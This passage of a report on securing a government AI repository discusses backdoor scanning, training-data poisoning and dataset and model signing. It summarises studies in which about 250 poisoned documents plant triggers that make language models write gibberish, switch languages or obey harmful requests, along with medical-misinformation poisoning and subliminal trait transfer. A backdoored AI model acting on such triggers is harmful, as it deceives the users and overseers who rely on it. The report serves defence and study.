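For example, a treatment that cut the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and kept 95% of the model's accuracy would score 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For image classifiers, the best treatments scored above 0.9. For large language models, the top treatment on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored only 0.52, and the backdoors still worked about two-thirds of the time.

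Researchers have made some progress in removing backdoors from language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method of training against disturbances inside the model, which made removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be sure that nothing is left.

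Treatment would also create a practical problem for a public host, because it changes the weights. AIKosh would be distributing a model that the university in Pune never made or tested, and the treatment could make it worse at Marathi. AIKosh would do better to offer the original and let a ministry with an important use for the model treat and retest its own copy.

### What a public host could run today

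The easiest check is to compare a model's structure with the published design it claims to follow. Some backdoors are in the structure instead of the weights, and Reese and colleagues consider them relatively easy to find this way. If the contributor names the parent model, the host can also check which weights have changed. A change in a part of the model that the contributor says is unchanged would deserve an explanation.

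Weight analysis takes little computing to run but a lot to prepare. NIST needed 5 to 10 hours on a powerful AI processor to train even one of its simpler image models. Training a collection of 200 would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or about four to eight days on ten processors. The host would also need separate collections for other types of model, such as speech and translation. This work makes more sense for a national laboratory that can share its detectors with several hosts.

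Trigger inversion needs less preparation but more time for each model. One machine could scan all 329 of AIKosh's models in a little over a day at five minutes each, but would need almost two years at 50 hours each. For language models of up to about 14 billion weights, a scanner like Microsoft's is a better fit. Running several detectors would probably help, since TrojAI's testers found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from any single team.

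A specialist should review any alarm, because most alarms will be false if backdoored models are as rare as malicious files seem to be. If the test has reconstructed a trigger, the specialist can at least check whether it works and ask the contributor about it. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend sourcing data carefully, checking where models come from, filtering inputs and monitoring continuously, because no single safeguard is enough. The host can do some of this, but only the organisation that uses a model can monitor it in operation.

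A clean scan is stronger evidence against some kinds of backdoor than others. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a fixed-output backdoor, and a scanner finds such backdoors as often as Microsoft's did, in 36 cases out of 41. After a clean result, the chance that the model has one falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. The chance that it has a kind of backdoor the scanner can't recognise doesn't change.

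AIKosh could therefore justifiably say that it scanned a particular version of a model on a certain date, with named tools, and found no sign of the kinds of backdoor those tools can detect. It should add how often those tools detect backdoors in models of that type, if anyone has measured it. TrojAI provides no such figure for the Marathi speech model. No existing test can establish that a model has no backdoors, so AIKosh could not justify a badge that read only "no backdoors".

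## Poisoned and altered datasets and the checks that look for them

Many backdoors begin in the training data, so a host could in principle stop them before anyone trains a model. But there are far more datasets than models to check, and less research to draw on. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI's scope excluded detecting poisoned data in datasets, and they consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets fully.

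### Triggers, falsehoods and silent edits

In one kind of poisoning, an attacker adds records that pair a trigger with a desired behaviour, and a model trained on them learns the connection. The attacker doesn't need to alter the rest of the dataset.

Another kind of poisoning spreads a falsehood. If enough documents state that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't, a model trained on them may repeat the claim to anyone who asks. A reviewer can see the statement in the data but has to know the subject to recognise that it's false.

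Someone with permission to edit a dataset can also corrupt it by changing records without telling anyone. This requires no knowledge of AI, and the person may be a bribed employee, an official following orders, or a clerk who thinks they are correcting a mistake.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list different defences against outsiders and insiders. For people who can influence training data from outside, they list measures such as tracing where data came from, removing duplicates, scanning for poison and testing models on questions kept private. For insiders, they list audit logs, approval steps and dividing duties so that nobody can make a change alone.

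### How 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share an attacker controlled, often 0.1%. This made large models seem safer, because an attacker would have to supply a great deal of text to reach 0.1% of a very large dataset.

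The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which gave 72 models.

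The measure of success was perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in every size of model by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the tokens would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

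The pattern held in two more experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference.

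The backdoors in these experiments triggered simple behaviours, writing gibberish or switching languages, and a more complicated behaviour might take more documents to plant. Souly and colleagues didn't test any defences, or whether a backdoor planted in the first, longest stage of training survives the later stages, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. However, more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

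*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size. Its experiments fixed the share of poisoned text instead of the number of documents, so they don't directly contradict the earlier 250-document result, but they are a reason not to treat any one number as a safe limit.

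Even so, the finding is bad news for a repository that accepts uploads. A contributor could easily supply 250 documents in one file.

### False medical facts in a public collection

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, describes the best-known experiment on planting falsehoods in training data. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, with medical misinformation was enough to make the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose its model by benchmark score would not have noticed the problem.

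In the largest training set Souly and colleagues used, 0.001% would be about 1,500 documents the length of their poisoned ones. That is six times as many as their backdoor needed, but still a small upload.

The researchers poisoned text on some medical topics and left others alone for comparison. According to the study's supplementary information, most of the medical terms in The Pile came from PubMed's archives of journal articles and abstracts, which have had at least some editorial review. The names of specific medicines were among the rarest terms. A rare term appears in fewer accurate passages that could outweigh a false one, so a reviewer with little time might do well to start with rare terms.

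The researchers also built a screen that checks a model's answers against established medical knowledge, and it caught about 90% of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a report on the technology site Hackster. The screen could help a hospital that runs the model, but it wouldn't tell a repository which documents to remove.

The researchers simulated the attack by editing their own copy of The Pile, so they never had to get misinformation onto the web or past the people who compile training data.

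### How bad text gets into web data

Carlini and colleagues studied that earlier step in 2023. They estimated, according to Souly and colleagues, that an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. The estimate concerned access to the data, not how a model trained on them would behave. At the time, 0.27% seemed enough to be useful to an attacker. It is about 1,700 times the 250 documents' share of the largest model's training data.

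Researchers have also examined routes other than Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public discussion areas on websites, where people can post text without controlling the site. They also developed a way to estimate how much of that text would survive web crawling and dataset compilers' filters, which earlier work had largely ignored. They concluded that poisoning through such pages is feasible.

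A university that compiled a collection of Marathi web pages could therefore unknowingly upload an attacker's comments to AIKosh. AIKosh's identity checks would still confirm that the university was genuine.

### Ordinary-looking numbers that carry a trait

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that training data can also pass on a trait without mentioning it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student to name its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

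A reviewer who opened this dataset would see rows of numbers. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither human annotators nor leading AI models could reliably spot the risk in such data.

Researchers disagree about which conditions the effect requires. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started training from different random weights, and offered a theoretical explanation based on shared starting weights.

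Nief and colleagues found the effect even more fragile. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was weak or absent when the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions the student received before each question. In one test, a student chose wolves about 50% of the time when given the same instructions as in its fine-tuning. Without instructions, the figure fell to 13%, not far above the original model's 9%.

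In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradicted part of this. They saw the effect when they trained all the weights, and between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design. It was much weaker between different models, though:

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Typical rise among those students |
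|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The control students were trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. All the rows except the last come from the Pythia model family.

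Both papers may be right about the models they tested. Nief and colleagues mainly used chat models with 4 and 7 billion weights, while most of the models in the later paper had only 160 million and had never been trained to chat. Neither result shows what would happen with the largest models.

The main risk for a public host is data generated by an AI model. A model is most likely to pass on its traits when a developer uses its text to fine-tune another copy of the same model. A political bias passed on this way might do harm, though a preference for wolves would not. AIKosh's upload form for datasets has no field for the model that generated the data, and adding one would take almost no work.

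### US health datasets that changed without a note

On 5 March 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs changed a dataset on veterans' use of health care in 2021, replacing "gender" with "sex" in a column title and in the dataset's title and description. This was the first change since the dataset's publication in 2022, and on 1 May its change log was still empty. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), published in *The Lancet*, opens with this case.

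A Lancet article examined federal health datasets from late January to late March 2025, comparing the current wording with copies saved by the Internet Archive. Mather (2025) quotes its main results in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*. Of 232 datasets, 114 (49%) had changed substantially, and 106 of those had "sex" in place of "gender". Only 15 of the 114 (13%) recorded or otherwise indicated the change. In 89 datasets, the edits affected how the data were classified, for example in column headings. In the other 25, they affected only descriptions.

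The agencies didn't explain the edits. Freilich and Kesselheim suggest that the agencies might have made them to comply with a presidential directive against "gender ideology". Euronews (2025) quotes their view that the changes "might be politically motivated".

The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* describes the study's limits. The researchers compared only words, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had altered the numbers. Many federal datasets had no archived copy, so the 49% may not hold for them. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the edit made the labels more consistent, because the agency had been using both words for the same data.

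This was a failure of provenance because the agencies did not record their edits. There is no sign that anyone wanted to make a model misbehave, and the people who made the edits presumably had the authority to do so. But if a survey asked people about their gender and the column now reads "sex", a researcher may draw a false conclusion from accurate answers, and a model trained on the table may reproduce the error. If the agencies had logged the change, the researcher or the model's developer could have restored the old heading.

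A malware scan would not have flagged these files, and a check on the contributor's identity would not have either, because the genuine agency published them. AIKosh's version history would help in a case like this if it covers headings and descriptions as well as files.

### How many documents a reviewer must read

The obvious way to check a dataset is to read some of it. Suppose a collection of 10 million documents contains 250 bad ones, and a reviewer reads a random sample. If *N* is the number of documents, *b* the number of bad ones and *n* the number she reads, her chance of meeting at least one bad document is about

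1 − (1 − *b*/*N*)ⁿ

Here *b*/*N* is 1 in 40,000.

| Documents read | Chance of meeting at least one bad document |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 22% |
| 50,000 | 71% |
| 120,000 | 95% |

A person reading 120,000 documents at one minute each would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. On average, she would come across three bad documents, and about 247 would remain in the part she hadn't read.

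The calculation also assumes that she recognises every bad document she reads. If she recognises only half of them, she has to read about 240,000 documents for the same 95% chance. If the bad documents look like the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments, she cannot identify them by reading.

Sampling works much better on small datasets. If 250 of 10,000 examples are bad, a reviewer needs to read only about 120 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for this, so AIKosh's reviewers could reasonably read samples from them and use automatic checks for the large collections.

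### AIKosh's quality score and column figures

The upload instructions in AIKosh's manual don't explain how the platform calculates its data quality score. According to the manual, each dataset will have an "AI Readiness Score," which may be the data quality score under another name.

IUDX, another Indian data platform, gives an idea of what such scores usually measure. This exchange for city data lists timeliness, consistency, uniqueness, validity and completeness, and aims to express its measures as numbers between 0 and 1. Validity here means that the data follow the stated format, so a table could score well on all five and still contain false data.

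The column figures are more informative, because a reviewer can see what they refer to. For each column, AIKosh gives the number of distinct values, the empty cells, the mean, the median, the standard deviation (a measure of spread), and the minimum and maximum. These would expose a district with 9,000 millimetres of rain in a week, or a column accidentally filled with zeros. But none of these figures would change if somebody swapped the rainfall of two districts.

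AIKosh also lets users run read-only database queries on structured files in the browser, which could reveal the swap. A reviewer could compare each district's rainfall with its own figures for earlier years, and the two swapped districts would probably stand out. But the reviewer would have to think of making that comparison, and the tool doesn't work on recordings, pictures or ordinary text.

IndiaAI's *Expressions of Interest (EOI) for AIKosh Partners for Dataset Contributions* (2025) promises "backend validation" against the platform's quality standards, but its evaluation criteria don't include whether the data are accurate. IndiaAI also expects users to improve datasets by cleaning them together. That can work for a popular dataset with visible errors, but in August 2026 AIKosh had recorded only about four downloads per artefact, so most datasets probably have very few users who might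 notice a problem.

### Duplicates, outliers and comparison with the source

Duplicate searches and outlier detection are automatic checks that take little compute. Searching for duplicates can expose an attacker who has pasted the same text many times. Deleting the duplicates also removes harmless repetition, so it is worth doing even if nobody has attacked the dataset. An outlier detector flags examples that don't resemble the rest of the dataset, which would probably include pages of gibberish.

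Neither is much use against poison that reads like normal data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on a dataset of questions and answers in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned. The researchers removed duplicates, ran several outlier detectors and told them to flag 2% of what was left. This gave the detectors a hint that a real host wouldn't have. Most versions still found no poisoned examples. The best one missed the majority and had an F1 score of 0.378. (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are really bad with the share of bad examples flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

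*TraceGuard* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as an attacker's ability to adjust poisoned examples until they lack whatever feature the detector looks for. The paper proposes focusing on features that the attacker can't remove without weakening the attack. For instance, poisoned examples have to teach the model the same thing, so they must have something in common, even if each looks ordinary.

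Counting how often each number appears may sometimes reveal that a list came from a biased AI model. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher model's numbers with random ones that occurred equally often. These random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. A host that knew which model had generated a dataset could compare the dataset's number frequencies with those from an ordinary copy of that model.

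The best check for records that someone has quietly changed is to compare the dataset with another copy. Freilich and Kesselheim found the 114 altered datasets this way, using just the comparison tool in Microsoft Word. The other copy has to be kept where the person making the change can't reach it. If AIKosh imports a table from a ministry, it could regularly compare its copy with the ministry's and ask the ministry about any difference.

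A comparison can't establish which copy is right, and there is nothing to compare a newly collected dataset with. In either case, a reviewer can check a small sample against an authoritative source. She might ask the hospital that supplied a set of patient records to confirm 50 of them, or check a collection of medical advice against the official information for each drug. This is slow, but it tests whether the data are true, which the statistical checks can't do.

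### Using a language model as the reader

A language model can read all 10 million documents, so unlike a human reviewer, it doesn't have to rely on a sample. It should be fairly good at finding abuse, obvious nonsense and well-known falsehoods.

Checks on a dataset work much less well when the poisoned examples look normal. Those tested in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* included a language model that judged each example on criteria such as safety, privacy and relevance. It was also of little use, because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary, sensible answers.

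As with malware scanners, most of the alarms would probably be false. Even a model that detected all 250 bad documents and wrongly flagged only one clean document in 1,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms. A host could delete everything flagged in a large text collection, since losing 0.1% of it does little harm, but not in a register of hospitals, where every row matters.

### Training a small model on the data

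The most direct test is to train a model on the dataset and see how it behaves. The host can isolate the effect of a new contribution by training two small models, one with it and one without, and asking both the same questions. If, for example, only the first recommends a dangerous drug dose, the new data are the likely cause.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents affected their smallest model about as much as their largest, so a small model may be a fair and much cheaper stand-in for a large one.

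The host still has to ask the small model the right questions, because ordinary ones won't reveal a backdoor. The host can also run a backdoor detector on it, and detectors generally work best on small models. This might catch a poisoned dataset that passed every filter, and the model damaged in the process would be one that nobody intends to use.

A small model is a poor substitute when testing for subliminal learning, which is strongest between copies of the same model. The host would have to test the model its users are most likely to fine-tune, which may be large. *From Data to Behavior* describes a method that requires no training. It feeds an existing model an amplified version of the model's own internal response to the data and observes how its behaviour changes. In tests on three models with 12 to 32 billion weights, the method predicted unwanted biases and unsafe behaviour in about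 20% of the computing time that fine-tuning and testing would have taken.

With 35 to 40 new datasets a day, AIKosh could do this only for the few that matter most, starting with the text and speech collections that state-backed projects such as BharatGen use to train language models for the whole country.

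## Signing models and datasets

After a reviewer has checked a model, users still need to know that the files they download are the ones she checked. A hash on the model's page offers limited protection, because someone who breaks into the site can replace both the model and its hash. A digital signature is harder to fake, because making a valid one requires a secret key that the site doesn't have to store.

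The signer has two mathematically linked keys. She signs with the private key, which she keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Working out the private key from the public one should take an impractical amount of computation.

### From three files to one signature

The main standard for signing AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), developed by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes how it works.

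Suppose the Marathi speech model from the university in Pune consists of three files: the weights, a configuration file and a vocabulary list. The engineer runs a signing tool, which calculates a hash of each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. The tool signs the manifest with his private key. It then saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a fourth file, which the university publishes next to the model. Signing doesn't change the three original files, so the method works with any model format.

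A user who downloads the model runs the same tool. It checks that the signature fits the manifest and comes from the signer she expects. Then it calculates the hashes of the files on her computer and compares them with the manifest. Real hashes usually have 64 characters, but four made-up ones are enough to show what happens:

| File | Signed manifest | One file changed | One file added | One file missing |
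|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Configuration | a90b | **42fd** | a90b | **none** |
| Vocabulary | 3d58 | 3d58 | 3d58 | 3d58 |
| Script | none | none | **e617** | none |
| Result | | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a test on IBM's Granite model in which deleting the configuration file made verification fail.

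An attacker who edits the manifest to match an altered file invalidates the signature. The attacker could then sign the edited manifest with their own key or delete the signature. Verification therefore protects only users who know whose signature to expect and reject files without it.

Using one signature for the whole folder also matters. If the university signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old configuration file, and both signatures would be valid.

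Most of the work is in the hashing. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, timed it on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing and signing a 30-gigabyte Llama model took about a second and a half, partly because the server could read the files from memory. The largest Llama model, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes. To save time, their tool cuts a large file into chunks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, hashes each one, and then hashes the list of results:

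*H*(*H*(*C*₁) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*C*ₙ))

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means writing one result after another. If all of AIKosh's models took up 16 terabytes, it could hash copies of them in about four hours, even at the speed for the largest model.

### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS works with several kinds of key. With an ordinary key pair, the university creates the keys once and distributes the public one. Users must get the public key from a source they trust. Anyone who steals the private key can sign as the university until users learn of the theft.

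A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a certain public key belongs to a certain organisation. It makes the key easier to trust because users need to trust only the authority. A signer can also issue a certificate to herself, but that proves no more than the key alone does.

Sigstore, a free signing service for software, lets an engineer sign without keeping a long-lived key. He logs in with his existing Google, Microsoft or GitHub account. His computer creates a new key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to his account. He signs the manifest, and the tool sends the signature and certificate to a public log. He never needs the private key again, and it is useless to a thief who finds it a week later. Users can still check the signature years afterwards, because the log shows that he signed while the certificate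 was valid.

The log is hard to falsify. Its software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that final hash. This arrangement, called a Merkle tree, also makes it easy to prove that an entry is present, since the proof needs only about 30 hashes in a log with a billion entries.

Anyone can read the log, so it can expose misuse of a genuine identity. If somebody steals the engineer's password and signs a doctored model, the signature will be valid, but university staff who watch the log will see an entry that none of them made. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* points out that a dishonest employee would leave the same evidence. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, a user can also confirm that she has the same version as everyone else, not one that an attacker made for her.

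This depends on someone monitoring the log. Sigstore was still developing a program to do so when it released *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), its tool for signing models. Log entries contain hashes rather than the models themselves, so an outsider can see that the university signed something but not whether it is harmful.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files match the manifest and that someone with the signer's key or login signed it. It doesn't prove that the signer is honest, that the data is clean or that the weights have no backdoors. Jia Tan, for example, signed the compromised versions of XZ Utils. Open-OSS could also have signed its fake privacy filter, but only as Open-OSS. Signed statements about how a developer trained a model can give users more information, but they are still the signer's claims.

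A signature also doesn't cover copies that other people have altered, even for good reasons. Many people run compressed versions of language models because the originals need too much memory. Compression changes the weights, so the original developer's signature no longer matches them. Whoever compressed the model can sign the result, but that signature only identifies who made the compressed version.

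One way to check a compressed model is to compress the original again and see whether the result is identical. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression reliably. The researchers then chose four repositories with better records and supplied two missing settings themselves. They reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. The publishers could therefore have made most of these files checkable by recording a little more.

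AIKosh would have a similar problem if it converted contributors' pickle files to safetensors, because the contributor's signature wouldn't be valid for the new files. It would be simpler to have contributors convert their models before signing them.

The same procedure works for datasets, since any file can be hashed. The OMS format can cover datasets as part of a model's bundle, but *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) still listed dataset signatures as future work. *Sentry* (2025) describes a research system that authenticates both datasets and models, using Sigstore's signature format.

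Signatures would have made silent edits like those to the US health datasets easier to notice, because anyone who had kept an old signature could have found that the edited file no longer matched it. The agencies could have signed the new versions too, but that would have left a record of when they signed them. A dataset's title and description would also need to be in a signed file, since they often appear only on its web page. Datasets that change every day would need a new signature for each batch.

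### The case for signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that hubs give users no good way to check that a model is the one its publisher meant to release. A hub employee, an intruder or anyone with a stolen access token could replace the model. The paper cites an investigation that found 1,681 leaked tokens for Hugging Face accounts. Since nobody can prevent every theft, Meiklejohn and colleagues want publishers and users to be able to detect when a model has been replaced.

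The precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It followed a 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates. A website's owner can find false certificates for the site in the logs and complain, though the logs can't stop a company from issuing them.

The paper also considers the objections that other problems are more urgent, the tools are immature and signing adds too much overhead. Its timings are a good answer to the objection about overhead. For the immature tools, it suggests that hubs add signing themselves, so that developers of AI frameworks don't have to. The tools have improved since, although version 1.1.1 of the signing program, released in October 2025, was still labelled "alpha".

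The objection about urgency is harder to answer. The attackers published the fake privacy filter and the poisoned GGUF models themselves, so signatures would have made little difference. Signatures would have helped much more against the reuse of deleted account names, because a stranger who registers an old name can't sign with the previous owner's login. They would also have helped after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, because users could have checked their own models instead of relying on the company's finding that nobody had tampered with any.

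Meiklejohn and colleagues admit that a signature gives no information about what a model does or how its developer made it. They also warn that transparency measures could become "a check-box exercise that provides a false sense of transparency". Their co-author Mihai Maruseac chairs the OpenSSF signing project, so the group is partly recommending its own tool. This is a reason to look for independent evidence that signing prevents attacks in practice, though it doesn't undermine the timings. There is little such evidence so far.

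### Who signs and who checks

The best-known adopter of model signing is the chip company NVIDIA, which distributes models through a catalogue called NGC. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025. But NVIDIA's security documentation describes complete coverage as an "eventual goal", so some models in the catalogue may still lack signatures.

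NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them. Some of these models were made by other companies, such as a Llama model from Meta. The signature on that model proves that NVIDIA published the files, but it is not Meta's signature.

Kaggle has tried to make signing automatic for contributors. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload with the contributor's Kaggle identity and shows users that it is signed. However, someone who steals a Kaggle account can upload models with valid signatures. It is unclear whether Kaggle has since made the prototype a standard feature.

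Hugging Face has an older system that lets contributors sign their changes with keys they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models used it. That share may have changed, but experience with ordinary software gives little reason to expect many publishers to sign voluntarily. The main public collection of Python packages dropped a similar option in 2023 because few publishers used it and many of the signatures couldn't be verified. Maven Central, a large collection of Java packages, gets signatures by requiring them.

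No government AI repository appears to have announced that it signs models or datasets. AIKosh already requires contributors to register their organisations, so it could add a signing requirement more easily than an open hub could.

There don't seem to be any published figures on how often users verify signatures, but the available evidence suggests that few do. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically checks the hashes of downloaded files, but it leaves users to verify the signature themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to look up the exact version, download the model, signature and certificate, and run a separate command. An organisation with a security team might do this for every model, but a student on a deadline probably won't.

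*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that producers have begun to sign models, but that enforcing signatures during download "remains manual". Kliukovkin has proposed adding automatic checks to KServe, a widely used program for running models on servers. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle, because in tests, hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas reading all the files again afterwards added up to 53%.

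AIKosh could build the same check into the software people use to load its datasets and models. Users would then benefit from signatures without having to know about them or follow instructions.

### Guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is the most detailed industry guidance on signing models and datasets. CoSAI's members include Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Anthropic.

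CoSAI treats every signature as backing for a claim by a named party, such as that a model has certain hashes, was made by a certain process, or achieved a certain test score. Users first decide whose claims to trust, then check the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, they can stop trusting the signer.

Developers should sign a model as early as possible, ideally right after training, because an insider could otherwise alter it before publication. Users should verify the signature immediately after download and again just before loading the model. A user who needs only some of the files can check just those, but must then make sure that their software doesn't open the others.

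CoSAI also wants hubs to verify signatures between upload and download. They can then reject models with invalid signatures or files not listed in the manifest.

The guidance divides adoption into three levels:

| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | Signs each model so that users can detect changes and identify the signer |
| 2. Chains of signatures | Links a model's signature to those of the models and other components it came from |
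| 3. Structured claims and policies | Adds signed details about training, tests and compliance, and lets software accept or reject models automatically |

A repository that signs nothing should start with the first level, which needs no new information from contributors. The other two levels depend on records that many contributors don't keep.

Signing protects users from a malicious hub altering a model only if they verify the signature and know from another source who the signer should be. If they learn the signer's name from the hub's own page, someone who controls the hub can change the model, the signature and the name together. CoSAI's claim that signing means this risk is "completely eliminated" is therefore too strong.

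### Who should sign in a state repository

A government host can ask contributors to sign their models and datasets, sign everything itself after review, or do both. The choice affects what users learn from a valid signature and how much damage a thief could do with the host's key.

| Who signs | What a valid signature means | What someone could do with a stolen host key |
|---|---|---|
| The contributor | The university released these files | Nothing, because the host has no signing key |
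| The host, after review | AIKosh approved these files | Make any file look approved by AIKosh |
| Both | The university released these files and AIKosh approved them | Fake AIKosh's approval, but not the university's signature |

If only contributors sign, an intruder at AIKosh can't alter a model without breaking its signature. But users have to know which identity each contributor signs with, and the signatures don't show whether AIKosh has reviewed the files. A stolen university login would let someone sign bad models in that university's name, though not in anyone else's.

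If only the host signs, users need just one public key, and small contributors don't have to learn anything new. But trust then depends entirely on that key. Users could also easily mistake AIKosh's signature for a guarantee of safety, especially if its reviewers had looked only at the model's page. AIKosh should therefore publish a list of the checks its signature stands for. It could sign only files it had fetched and hashed, so a model that stays on Hugging Face would need at least a pinned link.

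Requiring signatures from both the contributor and AIKosh is the best option for models. AIKosh receives so few models that its staff could help each contributor sign. AIKosh would verify the contributor's signature, review the files, and then sign the same manifest. For the 35 to 40 datasets it receives a day, AIKosh could sign automatically at upload with the contributor's identity, as Kaggle does, then add its own signature after approval.

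The two signatures protect against different thefts only if the host doesn't control both. The signing tool works with private copies of Sigstore, so India could run one that accepts MeriPehchaan logins and keeps engineers' names off a foreign public log. But if AIKosh ran the service that issues the certificates, an intruder there might be able to issue one in the university's name and fake both signatures. A separate agency should run the certificate service, and the log should stay public so that outsiders can notice false entries.

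A thief with AIKosh's signing key could sign a harmful model and make it look approved. AIKosh would have to tell users to stop trusting the key, then sign everything again with a new one. If it had recorded every signature in a public log, it could compare the log with its own approvals to find the thief's entries. Users' software would have to reject signatures that weren't in the log, because a thief would otherwise have no reason to record hers.

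The host can make the signing key harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key, which the signing tool supports. The device should be kept separate from the machines that open uploads, because the July intrusion at Hugging Face began on one of those. An intruder who controls the computer attached to the device could still use it to sign files, so two officials should have to approve each signature. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a draft that has not been adopted as a standard, Sharif (2026) recommends hardware storage and the involvement of several people for an organisation's most important key. Sharif notes that someone who steals that key can forge the entire chain of signatures that depends on it.

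### Signature algorithms and quantum computers

OMS lets signers choose among key systems, but its tools mostly use ECDSA, a common signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. Sigstore's default is the P-256 curve with the SHA-256 hash function. The signing tool's instructions for hardware devices also allow the larger curves P-384 and P-521. According to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), Sigstore's wider software now also supports RSA and Ed25519, though each program can restrict which algorithms it accepts.

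A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key and forge signatures. Post-quantum algorithms are meant to resist this, but the documentation for version 1.1.1 of the model-signing tool doesn't list any. Sigstore (2025) had added one, ML-DSA, to its data format for developers to experiment with. Before supporting it in its public service, Sigstore was waiting for a reliable version in the programming language the service uses. Trail of Bits has written an implementation to show that Sigstore's new design can support the algorithm.

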